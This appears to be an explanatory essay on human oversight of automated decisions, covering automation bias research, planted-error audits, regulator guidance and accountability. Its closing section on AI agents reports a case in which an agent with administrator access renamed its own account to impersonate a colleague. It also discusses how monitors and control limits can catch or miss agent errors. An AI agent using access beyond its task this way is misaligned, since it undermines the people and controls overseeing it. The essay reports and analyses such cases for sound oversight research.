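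An officer who hasn't seen the score can't anchor on it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before relying on AI. In one, participants decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and in the third they had to wait for it. The 199 participants were choosing which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. They followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the AI simply showed its answer and an explanation.

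The participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced deference most, so a bank that introduced such a design should expect complaints. Some officers might type a token first answer just to see the score. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the designs than others did.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide weaker support for judging first. In their third experiment, 999 people priced every flat before they learned there was a model. Those who later saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. The procedure had changed in other ways too, so the improvement may not have come from judging first.

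The method adds time to every file. If officers review 5,000 files a month and spend two extra minutes on each recording a first view, the bank needs another 167 staff hours a month. The method also works only if the officer has something to judge. An officer who reads that Brandt has an unpaid debt will probably refuse her with or without the score. And people can become attached to their own first answers, including wrong ones, and ignore good advice.

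### Showing uncertainty and pointing out oddities

A confidence score takes almost no time to read and could direct the officer's attention to doubtful files. Bansal and colleagues showed participants a score in every AI condition, so their results don't isolate its effect. In a sample of comments, 22 per cent of participants said they had used the score. One accepted anything above 85 per cent, which lets confident errors through, as an automatic confidence threshold does.

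The researchers also tried a display that always argued for the AI's answer and added the case for the alternative when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less when its confidence was low, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. A reviewer who doubts an answer still has to find the right one. For example, an officer who learns that the software has low confidence in its answer about Brandt needs a way to establish whose debt it is.

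Pointing out what is unusual about the case itself looks more promising. The message about the flat's odd layout did this without requiring anyone to understand the model. For Brandt, the equivalent would be "The date of birth on this court record differs from the applicant's." Such a warning takes seconds to read, but someone has to anticipate the oddity and program the check. If the software issues too many warnings, officers will learn to dismiss them.

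### Training and accountability

Telling staff to be careful is a weak form of training. The EDPS recommends showing them real failures and how to respond. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tried this with 24 people who managed a simulated industrial process. Participants who had experienced failures during training checked more of the information behind the system's advice. They still didn't check everything, and 24 people are too few to show much about how many wrong decisions such training would prevent.

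*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid, but no better at noticing problems the aid had failed to mention. A trained officer may therefore question a false debt on the screen but still not ask about Brandt's new employment contract, because the system has no field for it.

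Half a day of training for 20 officers takes 80 hours in total, less than half the time the bank would spend each month on recording first views. But training can't make up for a lack of time. The manager in the ICO's case study had learned to review every score but still skipped the red ones.

Accountability can help reviewers judge better, depending on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. A bank could apply this by interviewing officers about their reasons for a random sample of decisions, including those where they agreed with the system. Requiring explanations only when officers override the system makes disagreement riskier and is likely to increase deference. The interviews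 take time, and officers may see them as disciplinary if a manager conducts them.

### Second reviewers

The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important decisions, either after the first reviewer or in parallel without knowing that reviewer's answer. But a second person seems to add little when both sit in front of the same screen. In the aviation study by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions and to miss problems the automation hadn't flagged.

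Independent reviewers could do better, depending on how the bank combines their answers. In the earlier example, software got 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and officers corrected 40 per cent of the errors but wrongly changed 3 per cent of the correct decisions. Suppose two such officers review every file independently.

| Rule for overturning the software | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
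|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| One officer decides | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Either officer can overturn | 320 | 561 | 741 |
| Both must agree to overturn | 80 | 9 | 429 |

Letting either officer overturn the software makes matters worse, because their mistaken overrides add up. Requiring both to agree leaves fewer errors than having no review, but it helps only 80 of the 500 people whose cases the software got wrong. That rule might suit a routine quality check, but it would be a poor one for appeals, where each applicant needs a fair chance to win. Either rule doubles the reviewing time, and the benefits shrink if the officers have the same training and prejudices.

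### Planted errors

Airport scanners use a system called Threat Image Projection to keep staff alert. It inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they noticed. The EDPS suggests similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions, though it gives no figures on how well they work.

Indirect evidence supports the idea. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice with feedback, in which targets were common. This made them more willing to report targets when targets became rare again. That willingness can reduce misses, but it may also produce more false alarms, which are harmful when the software is usually right.

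If the bank plants 100 false files among the 5,000 that officers review each month, officers will spend about eight hours a month on the planted files, at five minutes each. Someone also has to write plausible files and ensure that no planted result reaches a real applicant. Staff may feel that their employer is trying to trick them, and will probably accept the exercise more easily if the results are used for training and not for pay reviews.

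### How to measure a review

Managers often look first at the override rate, because the software can count it. Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong in each of two offices, and officers in each office override 50 decisions. In one office, the overrides correct all 50 errors. In the other, they correct 5 errors and overturn 45 right decisions, which leaves 90 wrong decisions. Both offices have an override rate of 5 per cent, the same as the software's error rate.

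The override rate becomes more useful if someone also knows the error rate. For yes-or-no decisions, let e be the software's error rate and o the override rate. The share of wrong decisions after the review must be

at least |e − o| and at most e + o

In the two offices, this means that anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent of final decisions could be wrong. But if the software is wrong 20 per cent of the time and officers override only 1 per cent of its decisions, at least 19 per cent of final decisions are wrong. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. If Viogén is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, at least 15 per cent of the final assessments are wrong, and if it is wrong in 3 per cent, as few as 2 per cent could be. To estimate how often its software is wrong, an organisation needs experts to examine a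 random sample of decisions.

Planted errors give a direct estimate of what share of mistakes reviewers catch. If reviewers find 60 of 100, the true rate is probably between about 50 and 70 per cent. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 21 points either way, too wide to compare two reviewers. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones, since some kinds are much easier to catch than others.

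Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to detect that problem in software security, where one AI model may check another's code. It compares how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted:

ρ = miss rate on the builder's flaws / miss rate on planted flaws

A value of 1 suggests that the two fail independently, and a higher value suggests that they tend to miss the same errors. A bank could use the same test. If its officers miss 40 per cent of planted errors but 60 per cent of the model's known mistakes, ρ is 1.5, and the planted errors make the review look better than it is. However, the bank can calculate ρ only from the real mistakes that somebody has found. Ghanem also notes that a person who reads the machine's output before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

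The time spent on a case can show that a reviewer couldn't have read it. Bansal and colleagues discarded participants whose median time on a review was under 2 seconds, compared with a typical time of around 17. A bank could similarly look for officers who close 20-page files in eight seconds. It should calculate the times separately for approvals and refusals, since an average can hide a manager who spends ten minutes on each green candidate and five seconds on each red one. A long time is weak evidence of a careful review, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else.

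In a blind second review, another officer decides a sample of files without seeing the software's output or the first officer's decision. Suppose a bank's first officers confirmed 200 refusals, and the blind reviewers would have approved 30 of those applicants. Those 30 approvals alone don't show deference, because officers also disagree when neither has seen the software's output. To measure that ordinary disagreement, the bank should have pairs of officers decide another sample of similar files blind. If the second officer approves 10 per cent of the applicants the first refuses, the bank should expect about 20 of the 30 approvals even without the software's influence, and the software may have influenced the other 10 decisions. Experts would still have to establish which decisions were right.

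Raw agreement can flatter reviewers too. If two officers each refuse 90 per cent of applicants at random, they will agree on 82 per cent of files by luck (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the officers agree on 91 per cent of files, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance-level and perfect agreement.

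An organisation that records first judgements can also measure how much the software changes its reviewers' minds. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the "weight of advice", which is the size of the change in a person's estimate divided by the original gap between that estimate and the model's. If an officer first puts Brandt's chance of repaying at 0.95, sees the software's 0.87 and settles on 0.89, the weight is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. A high weight is desirable when the software is right, so the bank should compare the weights for outputs that later prove right with the weights for those that prove wrong. If the two are equal, officers aren't distinguishing good outputs from bad ones.

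The right measures depend on the purpose of the review. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between detecting errors and achieving "synergy", where people and software together outperform either alone. The catch rate is enough to measure error detection, but to measure synergy the bank also needs to count the correct decisions that officers wrongly overturn.

### What the regulators recommend

The EDPS says the design of human oversight should be based on empirical evidence. Its own recommendations vary in how well they meet that standard, as do those of the UK regulator, the ICO. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, recommends practical controls such as a log of overrides. Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* reports the ICO's earlier suggestion that a confidence score could show reviewers when to look more closely.

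| Practice | Recommended by | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the output | EDPS, for tasks that aren't urgent | Fairly good, from laboratory tasks |
| Explanations | EDPS, with warnings | Mixed; best when they make checking easier |
| Confidence scores | EDPS, ICO in 2019 | Limited; depends on accurate scores |
| Training on real failures | EDPS | Some, from small experiments |
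| Second reviewer | EDPS | Weak for crews who work together |
| Planted errors or misleading information | EDPS, ICO as an option | Indirect, from visual searches |
| Manageable caseload | EDPS, ICO | Indirect; people check more when it takes less effort |
| Access to the original facts and new evidence | ICO | Little, though it fits field evidence from Allegheny County |
| Log of overrides and reasons | ICO | None as a remedy; useful for measurement |

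The regulators put much emphasis on working conditions such as time, authority and independence, which laboratory experiments seldom vary. An online worker who checks beer reviews, for example, has no manager to fear and no backlog. These conditions still deserve attention, but with so few experiments on them, it is important to measure the results, because a bank could meet every condition and still have officers who miss most errors.

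The British approach relies heavily on records. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft, tells organisations to record how a person was involved and to apply its criteria to every decision, because spot checks leave the remaining decisions without human involvement. *Human review* adds that organisations should log the reasons for overrides and be able to reverse a "rogue" reviewer's decisions. Requiring reasons only for overrides makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, a drawback that Beck and colleagues' experiment points to. Requiring a short note on every decision, or on a random sample of confirmations, would even out the effort.

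The UK rules may still change. The ICO plans to use its draft guidance in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO was still gathering evidence for the code in October. The code could require organisations to report how many planted errors their reviewers catch. This would give the regulator more information than a count of overrides.

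## Who answers when human oversight fails, and what could replace it?

Suppose a credit officer confirms Ilse Brandt's refusal without opening the court record, and she later proves that the debt belongs to someone else. The bank can reply that a trained employee checked the file, and then discipline that employee. The software company can reply that its manual told banks to verify court records. Both replies may be true, but neither changes the officer's working conditions, with 40 files waiting and a screen that shows only a score.

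Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, thinks such policies encourage this outcome. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The policies rely on people to correct an algorithm's errors and biases and to allow for individual circumstances.
2. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight reassures governments and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that they should have fixed or rejected.
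4. When an algorithm does harm, its buyers and makers can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.
5. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as enough to make an algorithm acceptable, and agencies should have to justify the algorithm itself.

### Testing the premises

The first premise describes the policies fairly. Of the 41 policies, 20 restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that staff are free to disagree with the software, and 7 require "meaningful" human input.

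The second premise is too strong if it means that people can't oversee software at all. Call workers in Allegheny County investigated many serious cases that had wrongly received low scores. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that in Michigan, 93 per cent of the fraud findings MiDAS made alone were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so we can't credit reviewers with the whole gap, and 44 per cent is still a terrible error rate. But Green needs only the weaker premise that nobody should assume oversight works without testing it, which the experiments support well.

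Green supports the third premise partly with *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a program that predicts rearrest, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. This reasoning is circular. Courts have no reason to use a score that is acceptable only when it changes nothing, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

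Austria's public employment service similarly praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

These cases show that officials used human discretion to defend an algorithm, but not that they would otherwise have given it up. Robodebt and MiDAS went ahead with little human oversight, so an agency determined to use a system may not need to defend it that way. Green has a better argument, which doesn't depend on what officials would have done. He argues that some systems would be unjust even with perfect reviewers. A Dutch official who never made a mistake would still have reclaimed a whole year's childcare allowance over one missing signature, because that was the rule.

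### The moral crumple zone

In a well-documented example of the fourth premise, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", said facial recognition had not failed, and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet, as Green points out, the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

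Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the pattern in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system over which that person had limited control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

The Detroit case fits the description only partly. The detective could have investigated further before the arrest, and so deserved some of the blame. But the detective didn't choose to give investigators a tool that, by the chief's own figure, produced about one correct match in 25. The people who made that choice criticised the investigation and avoided discussing their own decision.

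Elish traces the problem partly to how regulators certify technology. They count an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the plane, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned. A bank could do the same by certifying its model's average accuracy and printing "officer must verify" on the screen, which would make every missed error the officer's fault by definition.

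Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became public. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. The benefit scandals unfolded slowly, and governments rather than clerks bore most of the consequences.

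### Dividing the responsibility

Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) note in *Better together?* that the AI Act divides oversight duties between providers and deployers but doesn't directly regulate who pays for harm, although those duties will influence who has to answer for it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that many failures are outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should assign responsibility according to what each oversight arrangement can achieve, without making scapegoats of reviewers.

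Green doesn't want to excuse operators completely. Their accountability should depend on whether the agency should have been using the system at all, and whether anyone could reasonably have done the checking. Applied to Brandt's refusal, that might look like this:

| Party | What it controlled | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Credit officer | Whether to open the court record | Skipping a check that there was time and information to make |
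| Bank (deployer) | Caseload, training, input data, the decision to use the system | Assigning a check that officers couldn't do, or never testing whether they did it |
| Software company (provider) | The model, the review screen, the instructions | A screen that hid the evidence, or a limit it didn't disclose |

Planted errors could help separate the officer's fault from the bank's. If officers as a group catch only 40 of 100 planted errors, an officer who missed the error in Brandt's case was performing normally, and the bank's review is badly designed. If most officers catch 95 and this one catches 40, the bank has more reason to look at that officer, though it should still ask why nobody noticed sooner.

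### Evidence before use

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main way to regulate government algorithms. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a written justification and get it approved.

The agency would first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate. Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, who decides would depend on how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. A well-tested algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people alone should make it. In mixed cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless studies show that it improves their decisions.

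The agency would then need evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. It would run experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm, and plan how to monitor them afterwards. Finally, the public or an elected body would review the agency's case. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish reports on surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it.

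Robodebt would probably have failed at the first step. The public vote would protect people less reliably. Dutch officials and judges supported the all-or-nothing rule for years, and a council might approve a harsh system because voters like it. The proposal also covers only public agencies. A bank has no electorate, so a regulator would have to take the council's place.

While the AI Act was still a draft, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) made the narrower proposal that every high-risk use should require a test of human oversight. In its simplest form, the test compares outcomes under human oversight with what they would have been if nobody had intervened. The officers in the earlier example would fail because they increased the number of errors from 500 to 585. Articles 14 and 26 of the final Act don't require this comparison.

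Green explicitly rejects simply removing the human, although Walter counts Green among the researchers who would abandon oversight altogether. They disagree more about what should happen after a failed test. Walter would limit or prohibit the human oversight, whereas Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision. If the software is accurate and the reviewers are poor, Walter's approach probably produces fewer errors. But the decision would then be solely automated, so the bank would need a legal basis for that and a working appeal.

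Before giving up on reviewers, a bank could try telling them how their past decisions turned out. Walter describes an online experiment in which an explanation helped people recognise a biased algorithm but didn't improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their recognition of bias and their decisions, though a lender could give it only for loans it had granted.

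In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and builds that distrust into the design of their role. The idea comes from democratic theory, in which citizens can reasonably trust officials because institutions don't take officials' good behaviour for granted. At the bank, someone outside the lending department could check a sample of officers' decisions, including those where they agreed with the software.

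### What else the human is for

A test of accuracy is decisive only if accuracy is the purpose. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they notice a weakness in an algorithm and add a human to make up for it, as if the strengths of both would simply combine. Policymakers also rarely specify what the human is supposed to do. The paper distinguishes nine roles, which one person may combine:

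| Role | Purpose | Possible example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adapt a result to the circumstances | Notices the wrong date of birth |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Halts refusals when the court data fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more legitimate | Explains the lending policy |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Listens to Brandt |
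| Accountability | Carry liability or censure | Signs the refusal |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something, or represent human values | Appears in the bank's compliance report |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Holds refusals for a day |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keeps a post that software could fill |
| Interface | Connect users to the system | Helps Brandt complete the form |

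An officer can succeed in one role and fail in another. For example, an officer might treat Brandt with respect by listening carefully, yet miss the wrong date of birth and leave her without a loan. If an officer's only real function is to sign refusals, the bank has deliberately created a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when the system fails.

Corrêa and colleagues defend human involvement partly on grounds of accountability, since an overseer, unlike an AI system, can be legally liable. This is a weak reason to have a person review each case, because the deployer is normally a legal person that can already be held liable. The Dutch regulator, for example, fined Uber over decisions in which it found no human involvement.

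Their argument from empathy is better. A teacher who asks why a student keeps failing may learn that the student cares for younger siblings, and can then extend a deadline instead of recording another fail. Part of the benefit is still accuracy, because the teacher has found a relevant fact that wasn't in the marks.

The argument from legitimacy is that, in a democracy, anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply. A judge who sentences a thief could one day stand trial but a program could not, so on this view replacing the judge would be a loss even if the program made fewer mistakes. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, discusses this argument in a review of *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson.

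This seems a strong reason to keep people in charge of criminal sentences, and a weaker one for car loans, where nobody is judging Brandt's guilt. It also justifies human involvement only when the person really makes the decision. In the earlier example, human review left 85 more people in every 10,000 with a wrong decision, and they might reasonably have preferred the right one from a machine. A bank can avoid much of this conflict by giving a proper hearing to everyone who contests a refusal, instead of having someone spend a few seconds on every file.

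### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers, so that no single reviewer has to catch everything. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

Their example is software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores.

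| Layer | Overseer and information | Can detect | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager, with audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant | One applicant's garbled answers | A small disadvantage spread over thousands of people |
| Systemic | Technician, with benchmarks and fairness measures over time | Lower scores for a whole group | One applicant's broken microphone |
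| Compliance | Compliance officer, with reports from the other two | A pattern that amounts to unfair treatment | Problems that nobody measured or reported |

The manager can ignore a score, and the technician and the compliance officer can switch the scoring off. These powers are effective only if all three tell each other what they find.

Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on paper as a planning template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They did not measure whether the layers reduce errors in use.

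### When there is too much to review

AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in many steps, can make case-by-case review almost impossible. Suppose a bank employee receives 2,000 approval requests a day from the bank's agents. At ten seconds each, reviewing them takes more than five and a half hours, and each request shows a single step without the plan behind it. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact, and suggest that developers may also need to build limits into such systems before deployment.

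Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find out where the errors began and what could have stopped them. In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

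In the failed runs, the original error typically occurred about 18 per cent of the way through, and its visible result came much later. A person who checked only the final answer of a 100-step run would be seeing the result of a mistake made around step 18. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of runs, but no response removed the error. Extra warnings would therefore achieve little unless they stopped the run or reached someone who could stop it.

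Undoing the agent's work is also a partial answer, because restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Wang and colleagues found more promise in independent checkers that read the unused evidence, in task limits fixed at the start, and in rechecking the agent's beliefs against its surroundings.

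The study assessed which controls could have reached the errors, but it did not rerun the agents with those controls in place. A language model also did the annotation. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often the same checks would interrupt successful runs. The study didn't measure how well people judge approval requests, but the evidence on rare errors and heavy caseloads gives little reason for optimism about the 2,000 clicks.

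People can still decide in advance what an agent may do. A rule against changing user accounts would have blocked the renaming without anyone watching. The bank could let its agents collect documents and draft letters, but stop them from attaching a court judgment to an applicant unless the dates of birth match. It could require human approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. If those made up 20 of the 2,000 daily requests, the same employee would have more than 16 minutes for each. Other employees could check a random sample of completed runs and stop the system if errors increased.

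If no combination of limits, checks and sampling keeps serious errors to an acceptable level, the bank shouldn't use the agent for that task. Adding an employee to approve its requests would mainly provide someone to blame. People can also wrongly blame one of the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled the data mostly blamed one of the other agents.
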